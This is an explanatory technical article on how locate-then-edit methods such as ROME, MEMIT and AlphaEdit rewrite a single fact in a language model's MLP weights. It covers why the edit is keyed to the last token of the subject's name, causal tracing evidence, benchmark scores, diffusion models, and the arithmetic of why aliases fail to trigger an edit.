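# Why edits to a language model's facts depend on the last token of the subject's name

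## How a fact is edited in a language model's weights

Knowledge editing changes a particular fact in a trained language model by altering a small part of its weights, the numbers set during training. People use it to correct errors or update outdated facts, because retraining a large model for one fact would cost too much. The best-known family of techniques, locate-then-edit methods, finds the internal states that matter for a fact, then changes the weights that produce them. The first of these methods was ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in 2022, followed by MEMIT later that year and AlphaEdit in 2024.

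All three tie the new fact to the last token of the subject's name. Such an edit usually works when a prompt names the subject the same way the edit did. It can fail when the prompt puts the subject after the relation, uses a different name or a pronoun, or only implies the subject. The cause is the arithmetic of the edit, which a single example can show.

Researchers in this field write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead, they compute an edit from a sentence such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", called the edit prompt. Before the edit, the model continues this prompt with "Seattle". After the edit, it should continue this prompt and other wordings of it with "Paris", and still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.

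### What the model computes at each token

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that does the splitting, cuts "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so the last subject token in the example is "le". Each token gets a vector, its hidden state, which then passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the model of 1.5 billion parameters on which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first tried ROME, has 48 layers. Every layer adds two vectors to the hidden state of every token:

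h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾

Here h⁽ˡ⁾ is the hidden state after layer l, a⁽ˡ⁾ is the output of the layer's attention, and m⁽ˡ⁾ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network). Attention carries information from one token to another. At "le", it can bring in what the model computed at "Space" and "Need", which is how one vector comes to represent a name split into several tokens. The MLP processes each token separately, so it can use information from other tokens only after attention has brought it in.

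In these models, the computation at each token can use only that token and the ones before it. In the edit prompt, the hidden state at "le" therefore depends only on the text "The Space Needle", and the later words "is located in the city of" cannot change it. If other words came before the name, they could also affect the hidden state.

The model predicts the answer at the last token of the prompt, here "of". Attention has to carry whatever the model retrieved at "le" to "of" before the model can output "Seattle" or "Paris".

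### The second MLP matrix as a store of keys and values

An MLP consists of two matrices with a simple function between them:

k = σ(W₁ γ(h + a)), and then m = Wk

The function γ rescales the incoming vector. The first matrix, W₁, expands it, usually to four times its length. The function σ acts on each number separately, and the second matrix, W, returns the result to the original length. The vector k that enters the second matrix is the key, and the vector m that comes out is the value.

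The names "key" and "value" come from Geva and colleagues, who argued in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) that each unit in the middle of an MLP acts as a separate memory. The unit responds to some pattern in the input and contributes a vector that represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern. Meng and colleagues instead took all the units together as a single key and treated W as a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a similar vocabulary, with the activations in the middle of the MLP as its keys.

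An associative memory of this sort stores pairs of keys and values in a matrix W. If the keys are the columns of a matrix K and their values are the corresponding columns of a matrix V, then W is chosen to minimize the squared error between WK and V. Multiplying W by a key looks up its value. All the pairs share the same numbers in W, so adding a new pair disturbs the old ones to the extent that their keys overlap with the new key. Any key, including one that was never stored, returns some value, and keys that are close together return values that are close together.

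Meng and colleagues treat the key at "le" as a representation of the subject, while *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes keys as encoding the subject and the relation together. For a prompt like "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the first description is correct, because the relation comes after "le" and the causal rule prevents the key from depending on later tokens.

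### ROME in three steps

**Choosing the key.** By causal tracing (corrupting the subject's tokens, then restoring single internal states to see which recover the answer), Meng and colleagues picked the last subject token as the write position, the token whose internal state supplies the key. In GPT-2 XL they made the edit at layer 18. The key at "le" varies with whatever text stands before the name, so they put random text in front of "Space Needle", read off the key each time, and took the average:

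k* = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s)

Here s is the subject, xⱼ is the j-th random prefix, N is the number of prefixes, and the result, k*, is the edited key. The main text of the paper gives N as 50, with model-generated prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, while the appendix gives 20 prefixes, ten of 5 tokens and ten of 10 tokens. The difference probably matters little, because using longer prefixes or more of them changed the overall score on the paper's benchmark by no more than 0.1. Using no prefix lowered it from 89.2 to 86.1. This step doesn't use the relation or either city.

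**Finding the value.** The next step looks for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer-18 MLP outputs it at "le". An optimizer adjusts a trial vector z for up to 20 steps to reduce the sum of two terms, while the model's weights stay fixed. The first term is the negative log-probability of "Paris" after the edit prompt, averaged over the random prefixes. The second measures how much z changes the model's prediction after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. The resulting vector is v*. The relation enters the edit only through v*, which represents "located in Paris" as a property of whatever the key picks out.

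The remaining step is to insert the pair by changing W so that it maps k* to v* while mapping all other keys to roughly the same values as before. Meng and colleagues state this as a least-squares problem in which W'K must stay as close as possible to V, subject to W'k* = v*. This problem has an exact solution.

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The symbols are these:

- W is the second MLP matrix at the chosen layer before the edit, and W' is the same matrix afterwards.
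- k* is the edited key, and v* is the new value.
- C is KKᵀ, which records how strongly the numbers in a key vary together. Nobody has the full list of keys a model uses, so the method estimates C from the keys at 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, whether or not those tokens belong to the name of anything. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- The raised ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that a row times a column gives a single number.
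- Λ is a vector. It points from the value that the old matrix returned for k* towards the value that the new one should return.

If W was already the best fit to the old pairs, then WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint, with Λ as its multiplier, gives W'KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (W' − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, which rearranges to the update above. Requiring W'k* = v* then determines Λ. The added matrix is one column times one row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. The whole edit took about two seconds on a single graphics card.

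It helps to ask what the new matrix does with some other key k, from some other token in some other prompt. Substituting the formula for Λ gives:

W'k = Wk + (v* − Wk*) × [(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*]

The part in square brackets is a single number, the whitened similarity between k and the edited key k*. When k is k*, the number is 1 and the MLP returns the new value. When the number is 0, the MLP returns what it did before the edit. For values in between, the edit adds a fixed vector, scaled by the number, to the MLP's original output.

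The size of the edit's effect at a token depends only on how well that token's key matches k*. The new weights act on every token of every prompt and contain no test for whether a sentence is about the Space Needle. If a prompt refers to the tower but none of its tokens produces a key close to k*, the edit has little or no effect, even when the reference is obvious to a human reader.

A related limit, which Meng and colleagues noted in their own paper, is that each edit changes a fact in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

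### Many facts and several layers

ROME writes one fact at a time into one layer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT to write thousands at once. MEMIT also writes at the last token of the subject's name, but it spreads each change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The paper's reason for spreading the change is that edits hold up better when the change to each weight is small.

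For each fact, MEMIT first searches for a target hidden state z at the last subject token of the top layer in the run, layer 8, such that the model would give the new object. It then works upwards from layer 3. At layer l it takes the gap that still remains between z and the actual hidden state at layer 8, divides it by the number of layers left, and writes that portion into the layer's second MLP matrix:

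portion at layer l = (z − h⁽ᴸ⁾) / (L − l + 1), with L = 8

Layer 3 therefore gets a sixth of the gap, layer 4 gets a fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8 gets the remainder, so the shares are roughly equal. After editing each layer, the method runs the model again, because changing a lower layer alters the keys in higher layers. MEMIT was still the reference method in autumn 2026, when *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) used it to represent the whole family of methods.

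Within a layer, MEMIT writes all the facts at once with the update Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹. The columns of K₁ are the edited keys, the columns of R are the changes wanted in their values, and C₀ is the Wikipedia estimate of C multiplied by a weight that protects the old pairs (15,000 for GPT-J). For a single fact, with r as the change wanted, this reduces to r(C₀⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (1 + k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*), which is ROME's update except for the extra 1 in the denominator. Because of that 1, MEMIT falls slightly short of the target value, while ROME reaches it exactly. Meng and colleagues attribute ROME's better results on reworded prompts at small numbers of edits to this difference. The update depends on the match between keys in the same way in each layer.

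MEMIT handles large numbers of edits much better than ROME. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J produced the new object over the old one in 98.9% of cases. After 10,000 edits with ROME, applied one after another, the figure was 50.2%, and performance had begun to deteriorate at 32 edits.

Most later work in this line has tried to make edits accumulate safely. AlphaEdit projects MEMIT's update onto directions that a large sample of existing keys hardly uses, so the layer's output for those keys stays the same. For a single fact, Pk* replaces C₀⁻¹k* in the formula, where P is the projection, and the change at any token is again proportional to how well its key matches k*. After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, Fang and colleagues measured 98.9% success for AlphaEdit and 65.7% for MEMIT.

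Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same figure for AlphaEdit on that model and a good one on Qwen2.5-3B, but success fell to about half by 5,000 edits. On Phi-3 and Gemma-2, the method did not work even at 2,000. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the architecture is the cause. Gemma-2, for instance, rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the hidden state, and the calculation of the update does not account for this. The text used to estimate C can also matter. In *Moir* (2026), AlphaEdit reduced Qwen3's scores in mathematics and programming to close to zero when it used statistics from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, but the scores stayed near their starting level with a different estimate.

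The write position has stayed the same throughout these developments. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares MEMIT, AlphaEdit and EMMET (an extension of ROME to many facts at once), and defines the key for all three as the activation at the subject's last token. It edits layers 4 to 8 in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B, and contributes a way to apply edits one by one that gives the same weights as applying them together. Add-ons such as RECT, PRUNE, AdaEdit and SPHERE trim the update after another method has computed it. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) lists BetaEdit, EvoEdit and LOKI as successors to AlphaEdit, all of which deal with long sequences of edits.

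### How researchers score an edit

Most of the numbers in this literature come from two datasets. One is CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues made for the ROME paper. Each of its 21,919 records specifies a false fact to write into the model. Meng and colleagues chose false facts because they reasoned that an edit is an easy test if the new answer is already fairly likely under the model. One record changes the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow. It contains an edit prompt ("The headquarters of Gazi University is in"), paraphrase prompts such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", and neighborhood prompts about other institutions in Ankara, for which the model's answers should not change.

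Three scores come out of this:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the old one on the edit prompt.
- The paraphrase score, often reported as generalization, is the same share on the paraphrase prompts.
- Specificity is the share of neighborhood prompts on which the true object is still more probable than the new one.

ROME became known for its 2022 results on GPT-2 XL, which came from tests on 7,500 records with one edit at a time. Fine-tuning here means ordinary further training of one layer on the new fact, and MEND trains a second network to propose changes to the weights.

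| GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, 2022 | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning got the new fact in, but it also moved many of the neighbors. ROME left them nearly as they were.

The other dataset, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), is older and consists of questions with true answers. One record contains the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" (1958), a rephrased version, and an unrelated question to test specificity. Scoring is stricter than on CounterFact because the right answer has to be the model's top prediction. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 99.8 for efficacy and 24.2 for specificity, the same specificity as the unedited model. However, Meng and colleagues consider the specificity test insensitive, because damage tends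 to show up on related subjects and the zsRE questions are about arbitrary ones.

CounterFact's scoring is lenient. An edit passes if the model gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Seattle", even if "Paris" is still improbable. With ROME, the new object's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edit prompts and 62.7 on the paraphrases. Liu and colleagues count a CounterFact edit as successful only if the new object is the model's top answer. After 1,000 edits to Qwen3-8B with their version of MEMIT, 98.8% of edits passed on the edit prompt but only 54.4% on paraphrases. The stricter rule surely accounts for some of the drop from 96.4% in 2022, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the model, the method and the number of edits also differ.

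The paraphrase prompts also change only the wording around the subject's name, which always appears exactly as it was spelled in the edit. Meng and colleagues built these prompts by inserting the name into sentence templates written for each relation. In some records, an irrelevant sentence comes first, as in the one they print about the American football player Percy Snow.

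## Choosing the token at which to write the edit

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit take the edited key from the last subject token, although they could take it from any token of the edit prompt because every token passes through the same MLPs. In "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the last subject token is "le", the only token whose key depends on the full name and nothing after it. At "Space", the model computes the same key for "The Space Shuttle" as for "The Space Needle", so an edit written there would affect both. At "of", the key also depends on the words "is located in the city", so rewording them would change it.

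Meng and colleagues settled on the last token of the subject's name by tracing where GPT-2 XL recalls facts and then trying edits at other tokens. The editing tests are better evidence, because tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit and, for some names, points to an earlier word.

### How causal tracing works

Causal tracing looks for the internal states that a model needs in order to recall a fact. It runs the model three times on the same prompt:

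1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, so the probability of the right answer falls.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter replaces one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with the saved state from the clean run. Everything after that point runs as usual.

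*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-J, prompted about the Space Needle, gave "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% in the clean run and 0.1% in the corrupted run. If restoring a state at "le" makes "Seattle" likely again while "Space" and "Need" are still noisy, that state must carry enough information about the tower for the rest of the model to produce the answer.

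Two differences in probability summarize the runs:

total effect = P(answer, clean) − P(answer, corrupted)

indirect effect = P(answer, corrupted with one state restored) − P(answer, corrupted)

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the indirect effect is how much restoring a single state raises it again. Meng and colleagues set the noise's standard deviation to three times that of the token vectors and repeated each trace with ten samples of noise. Much weaker noise barely lowered the probability, so there was too little to restore.

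### What tracing found

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL could already complete correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state had a strong effect at the last token of the prompt in the final layers and at the last subject token in the middle layers. The first effect is expected because the model produces its answer there. At the last subject token, the average indirect effect peaked at layer 15, where restoring one hidden state recovered 8.7 points, a little under half of the loss.

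To separate the effects of the MLPs from those of attention, they restored the outputs of each instead of whole hidden states. Restoring one layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighboring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6. These figures are not shares of the 8.7, because a hidden state already contains everything that the earlier layers added. At the last token of the prompt, attention had the larger effect, as expected if attention there brings in what the model retrieved at the name.

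Meng and colleagues also tested the role of the MLPs by restoring a hidden state at the last subject token while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring higher layers helped about as much as before. Holding attention fixed instead did not have this effect. It therefore seems that the middle MLPs must process the name before the model can use it to find the answer, which is why ROME edits an MLP.

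The last subject token might have stood out only because it was the last token to receive noise. In a test of this possibility, the token after the name also received noise. The effects became somewhat weaker but still centered on the last subject token.

The original 2022 paper found this pattern in models ranging from GPT-2 Medium (334 million parameters) to GPT-NeoX (20 billion). Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found it in two newer models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For the third of facts on which each model was most confident, restoring states at the last subject token recovered up to 86% of the lost probability in Llama 3 and 77% in Qwen2.5.

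The split in roles between MLPs and attention has been less consistent across models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. At the last subject token, the early MLPs had the larger effect in the GPT and Llama models, while the earliest attention layers had the larger effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

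Meng and colleagues saw a weaker version of this in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and suggested that models with fewer layers have to gather the name in just one or two layers. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 1B has only 16 layers and behaves like GPT-2 XL, while Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28. Size may matter too, because in the larger Qwen2.5-7B, Park and Jo found that attention had some early effect but the MLPs had a larger one.

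The difference seems to matter little to someone making an edit. Park and Jo used MEMIT to write 500 facts into the MLPs of Qwen2.5-7B at the last subject token, and the model produced the new object on all 500 edit prompts. The attention effect also appears at this token. According to Meng and colleagues in the MEMIT paper, early attention gathers the parts of the name there.

Models that take images as input may be an exception. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports the usual two places in every language model tested. In LLaVA-style models, which add image input to a language model, it reports only the later place, at the end of the prompt. These models did not use the early MLPs of their language model to recall facts, so editing those MLPs may not change answers about a picture.

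### Trying edits at every token

Tracing shows which states matter when a model recalls an old fact, but not where to write a new one. Meng and colleagues therefore ran ROME on GPT-2 XL with the key taken from different tokens and at different layers. They scored each combination of token and layer on paraphrases and on neighboring subjects.

Both kinds of score were highest for edits at the last subject token in the middle layers, and generalization peaked at layer 18, the layer that ROME uses. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalized poorly, damaged neighboring facts, or did both. This pattern is expected because a key from early in the name also matches other names, and a key from after the name varies with the wording.

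The sweep measures the outcome that an editor cares about. It also varies the layer along with the token, so the other tokens did not give worse results merely because the layer suited "le". Its main weakness is that it covers only one method on one model from 2019.

Park and Jo have since repeated part of it with MEMIT on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They compared edits at the first and last subject tokens, the first token after the name, and the last token of the prompt. Edits again worked best at the last subject token, and success fell sharply at the tokens after the name. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues still called the last subject token the most effective position in practice and cited the 2022 paper for that claim.

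Meng and colleagues also tried editing attention in the late layers, the other place they had identified by tracing. The edited model repeated the target words without a deeper change to the fact, a result they call regurgitation.

### Names in which an earlier word decides

The appendix to Meng and colleagues' ROME paper shows some clear exceptions to the averages. When GPT-2 XL recalls that Microsoft developed NTFS, a file system, the answer depends on the last letter of the name, as usual. In a very similar sentence about Windows Media Player, it depends on "Windows" rather than "Player". For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, it depends on "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it depends mainly on "Madame", presumably because the title suggests France.

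In some prompts, no token of the name matters much. In one, the model seems to use the word "performing", which is part of the relation, to predict that a person plays the piano.

Suppose someone changes the developer of Windows Media Player with an edit written at "Player". The edit changes what the MLP returns for the key at "Player", but it doesn't change the output at "Windows" unless the two keys are similar. Old information about Microsoft can therefore still reach the end of the prompt from "Windows", and the edit works only if the new value outweighs it.

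ROME can often arrange this for the edit prompt, because its search for v* accounts for whatever "Windows" contributes. But the edit adds a competing signal without removing the old one, so it might fail in a differently worded prompt where the old signal is stronger. This risk follows from how the method works, but tracing alone can't show how often such failures happen.

Writing the edit at "Windows" instead would be worse. In a model that processes text from left to right, the key at "Windows" is the same whether the next words are "Media Player" or "Phone", so an edit there would tend to change the developer of every product whose name starts that way. An edit at "Mitsubishi" would also affect facts about Mitsubishi Motors, and one at "Madame" would affect facts about many French women. The last subject token is the safer place to write the edit even for these names, although the model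 finds the original fact elsewhere.

### Why tracing is a poor guide to the layer

If edits can override information that the model retrieves elsewhere, tracing may be a poor guide to where an edit will succeed. Hase and colleagues tested this across layers by taking 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly, tracing each one, and editing each with ROME at nine layers. They scored an edit by how much it raised the probability of the new object, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing were a good guide, edits should have worked best at the layers where tracing had located the fact.

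They found that a larger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. The correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages need careful interpretation because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variance therefore probably comes from the last layer's poor score, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But the result also held for paraphrase and neighborhood scores, for GPT-2 XL, for facts from zsRE, and for MEMIT and fine-tuning.

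Hase and colleagues changed the task to resemble tracing more closely. In one version, they edited the model to give the correct answer despite noise on the subject. Tracing was most informative in this version, but it still explained only about 3% more of the variance than the layer did.

Some researchers hypothesize that many layers could store a given fact, and that some of them happen to do so. Each layer adds to the same hidden state, so an edit in one layer can override what several others have added. The hypothesis would be somewhat surprising if true, because later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones, and reordering a model's layers usually damages it.

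None of this refutes the choice of token. Hase and colleagues compared layers, using the largest tracing effect at any token for each layer. They accept that ROME works better on average at the last subject token, and credit tracing with showing that this token matters. They also point out that the evidence consists of averages. A stronger test would compare tokens fact by fact and show whether names like Windows Media Player behave differently under an edit.

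In practice, choosing the layer by trial works better. Park and Jo tried every group of four consecutive layers on a sample of 500 facts. The best group was layers 1 to 4 in Llama 3 8B and layers 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B, so a setting that works for one model may not suit another of similar size.

### Writing at the end of the question

A long passage of text used to edit a model may have no single subject. In such cases, it would be simpler to write the edit at the last token of the question. *Everything Is Editable* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested ROME and MEMIT with edits written at that token, using KEBench, which scores edits on an original question and a paraphrase of it.

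| Method and write position | Original question | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, last subject token | 77.9 | 68.4 |
| ROME, last token of the question | 44.1 | 23.6 |
| MEMIT, last subject token | 74.8 | 64.3 |
| MEMIT, last token of the question | 37.6 | 27.1 |

The paraphrase scores are low because the key at the end of a question depends on all of its wording. A rephrased question therefore produces a different key and may not trigger the edit.

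The drop on the original question is harder to explain this way, because the edit prompt itself should produce a key very close to the edited one. The choice of layers may be the cause. Meng and colleagues selected ROME's layers for their effect at the subject, and these early layers may not suit the end of a question, where attention has not yet brought in the fact.

The comparison therefore shows how much worse ROME and MEMIT perform when someone skips the step of locating the subject, which is the point Deng and colleagues wanted to make. It isn't a fair test of editing at the last subject token in general. Their method, UnKE, writes the edit at the last token of the question and, by their measurements, outperforms strong earlier methods on free text and structured facts. It uses a different kind of key and retrains a whole layer instead of one matrix. The last subject token is the right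 choice for ROME and its relatives, but a method built around another token can also work.

### Models with attention in both directions

The argument for editing at "le" depends on attention running only from left to right. We can test how much the convention depends on this by using masked diffusion language models, which start with blanks in place of the answer and fill them in over several steps. Their attention runs in both directions, so the state at "Space" can include information from "Needle" and from "is located in the city of". If the direction of attention were the only reason to prefer the last subject token, the preference should disappear in these models.

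Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, argue that the causal rule forces the usual choice in ordinary models, while in a diffusion model the position is open to experiment. They ran the experiment in October 2026 on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. They wrote each edit with a key from the first subject token, from the last one, or from the average over the whole name. After choosing a position on 4,694 edits, they checked the choice on 1,000 others, with these results:

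| Source of the key | Edit prompt | Paraphrases | Reverse questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subject token | 97.5 | 67.6 | 58.6 |
| Average over the name | 97.9 | 75.4 | 58.6 |
| Last subject token | 98.2 | 82.1 | 61.0 |

The method writes a separate edit for reverse questions, which give the object and ask for the subject. On the edit prompt, all three positions work almost equally well, but on paraphrases the last subject token outperforms the first by 14.5 points. Left-to-right attention therefore explains why an ordinary model has to process the whole name before the edit, but it doesn't fully explain why the last token is best.

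Park and Jo found a larger gap with a more direct adaptation of MEMIT. In LLaDA-1.5, a later version of the same model, edits at the first subject token succeeded on 68% of edit prompts, and edits at the last succeeded on 95%. Their test was stricter, since the new object had to appear in the model's output, while Guo and colleagues only required it to be more probable than the old one. Guo and colleagues also averaged each key over versions of the edit prompt with parts of the relation hidden, which may have made the first token more usable.

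LLaDA shows the remaining preference for the last token even though its developers trained it from scratch with attention in both directions. Inheritance therefore can't be the full explanation, but it may contribute in diffusion models that start from the weights of an ordinary language model, which gathers a name at the last token. Guo and colleagues suggest that later tokens in a name collect more of the surrounding context, so a somewhat wider range of prompts triggers the edit. They did not test this explanation separately.

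In DiffuGPT-m, a small diffusion model that began as GPT-2 Medium, Park and Jo found the strongest average tracing effect at the first subject token. Yet edits succeeded 91% of the time at the last subject token and only 62% at the first. The token with the strongest average effect was the wrong place to edit, so a stronger tracing effect at "Windows" than at "Player" is not a good reason to move the edit.

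Edits to diffusion models also work less well when their key depends on the wording of the relation. In LLaDA-8B, the first attention layer mixes the relation's words into the states of the subject's tokens. When Guo and colleagues let those tokens attend only to the relation's words at that layer, 84% of the layer's effect on recall remained.

They then applied ROME in nearly its original form, writing at the last subject token. On CounterFact, it succeeded on 96.9% of edit prompts but only 53.7% of paraphrases. In GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded on 96.4% of paraphrases. The models differ in many other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it fits the idea that ROME's high paraphrase scores in ordinary models come largely from a key that later words cannot change. Words before the name can change the key even in an ordinary model.

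## Checking whether a prompt triggers the edit

If someone uses ROME to change the Space Needle's location to Paris in a language model, one prompt may still produce "Seattle" for any of three reasons. The prompt may have no token whose key resembles the edited key, a token that refers to the tower may have a key that is only somewhat similar, or the key may match well but later layers restore the old answer. The output is the same in each case, so finding the cause requires checking the key as well as the answer. The repair depends on the cause, since bringing the keys closer together won't help if later layers restore the old answer.

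### How much of the correction a token receives

ROME adds the same vector, v* − Wk*, to the MLP's output at every token, scaled by the whitened similarity s(k) of that token's key:

(W' − W)k = (v* − Wk*) × s(k)

s(k) = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The vector v* − Wk* is the correction, and s(k) is the share of it that the token receives. A token with a share of 0.5 gets half of the vector that turns "Seattle" into "Paris". If the share is negative, the edit moves the output in the opposite direction. The share can also exceed 1, because doubling a key doubles its share.

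Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the same ratio to explain why long sequences of edits damage a model. Each token receives a share of every correction, and these shares add up over many edits. They computed the ratio between the keys of different facts in models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. Most values were close to zero but a few were large, so most unrelated facts receive almost none of a given correction, while a few receive a lot.

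An appendix to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) helps to explain why C⁻¹ appears in the formula. Write the share as bᵀk, where b is a vector that the editor may choose. The edited key must receive the whole correction, so bᵀk* = 1. If C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, then the average squared share on that text is bᵀCb. The choice that minimizes this average is

b = C⁻¹k* / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

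which is the b that ROME uses. Of all the updates with full effect at the edited key, ROME's has the least average effect on ordinary text. Nothing in this problem rewards a high share for other names of the subject. An alias gets a large share only if the model already gives it a similar key.

### An example with two numbers per key

Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let C = diag(4, 1), which means that the first number in a key has an average square of 4, the second has an average square of 1, and the two don't vary together. Let the edited key be k* = (2, 1). Then:

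C⁻¹k* = (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1)

k*ᵀC⁻¹k* = 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2

s(k) = (0.5k₁ + k₂) / 2

Suppose the old answer leads by 3 logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, and the full correction raises the new answer by 8 logits relative to the old one. Assume also that the effect is linear, so half of the correction adds 4 logits and a share s adds 8s. The new answer leads by 8s − 3 logits, so it wins if s is above 3/8, or 0.375.

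| Source of the key | Key | Ordinary cosine with k* | Share | Lead of the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | (2, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| Same name in a new context | (1.8, 0.9) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 4.2 |
| Alias | (2, −0.5) | 0.76 | 0.25 | −1.0 |
| Different entity | (1.2, 1.0) | 0.97 | 0.80 | 3.4 |

The alias does not trigger the edit, although its key has a cosine of 0.76 with the edited key. Most of that cosine comes from the first number, which is large in many keys and so does little to distinguish the subject. C⁻¹ reduces its weight. The second number is more distinctive, and its sign in the alias's key is the opposite of its sign in the edited key.

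The different entity gets 80% of the correction, so the edit also changes its answer to Paris if its old answer leads by 3 logits too. Changing the strength of the correction can't fix both this error and the alias's. The alias needs a full correction of more than 12 logits, which would give the different entity more than 9.6. Protecting the different entity requires a full correction below 3.75 logits, and Paris would then lead by less than 1 logit on the edit prompt itself. With only two numbers per key, unrelated keys overlap much more than they usually do in a real model, but the conflict is the same.

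The linear assumption is an approximation, because later layers rescale the hidden state and attention may take more or less from the token once its contents change. The threshold of 0.375 applies only to this example. A prompt in which the old answer leads by 6 logits would need a share above 0.75.

Ordinary cosines can mislead in real models too. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, compared keys for the same subject in statements, questions and instructions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The cosines were high, between 0.88 and 0.92, but C⁻¹ magnifies differences in directions that ordinary keys rarely use. After they edited several facts about one subject together, switching to another prompt form shifted the edit's output by an average distance of 26.1. The edited facts withstood random noise in the value only up to a distance of 23.3, and the new answers often failed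 to appear.

Facts edited alone had a much higher tolerance, 92.9, but that probably overstates how safe they are. For a single ROME edit, the size of the shift is the lost share multiplied by the length of the correction, and the whole shift lies along the direction that produces the new answer, while most random noise lies in other directions.

### What a different name does to the key

*Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the idea of a threshold to define two conditions for a good edit. The edit is robust if every key that refers to the subject retrieves the new fact, and specific if no other key does.

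Their derivation considers only the most direct route from the edit to the answer, in which one attention layer copies the MLP's output from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. With all of the attention on the name, robustness requires

kₛᵀC⁻¹k* ≥ (ε₁ + ε₂) / (‖(w_new − w_old)ᵀW_V‖ × ‖v*‖)

and specificity holds if

|kₒᵀC⁻¹k*| ≤ ε₃ / (max‖w − w_new‖ × ‖W_V‖ × ‖v*‖)

The symbols are these:

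- kₛ is any key that refers to the subject, and kₒ is any key that does not.
- ε₁ is the old answer's lead before the edit, and ε₂ is the lead that the new answer should have afterwards, both in logits.
- ε₃ is the lead that the correct answer to an unrelated prompt has over the new object.
- w_new and w_old are the vectors with which the model scores the new and old objects. The maximum runs over the vectors w for all possible outputs.
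- W_V is the matrix that attention applies to whatever it copies, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector or the corresponding size of a matrix.

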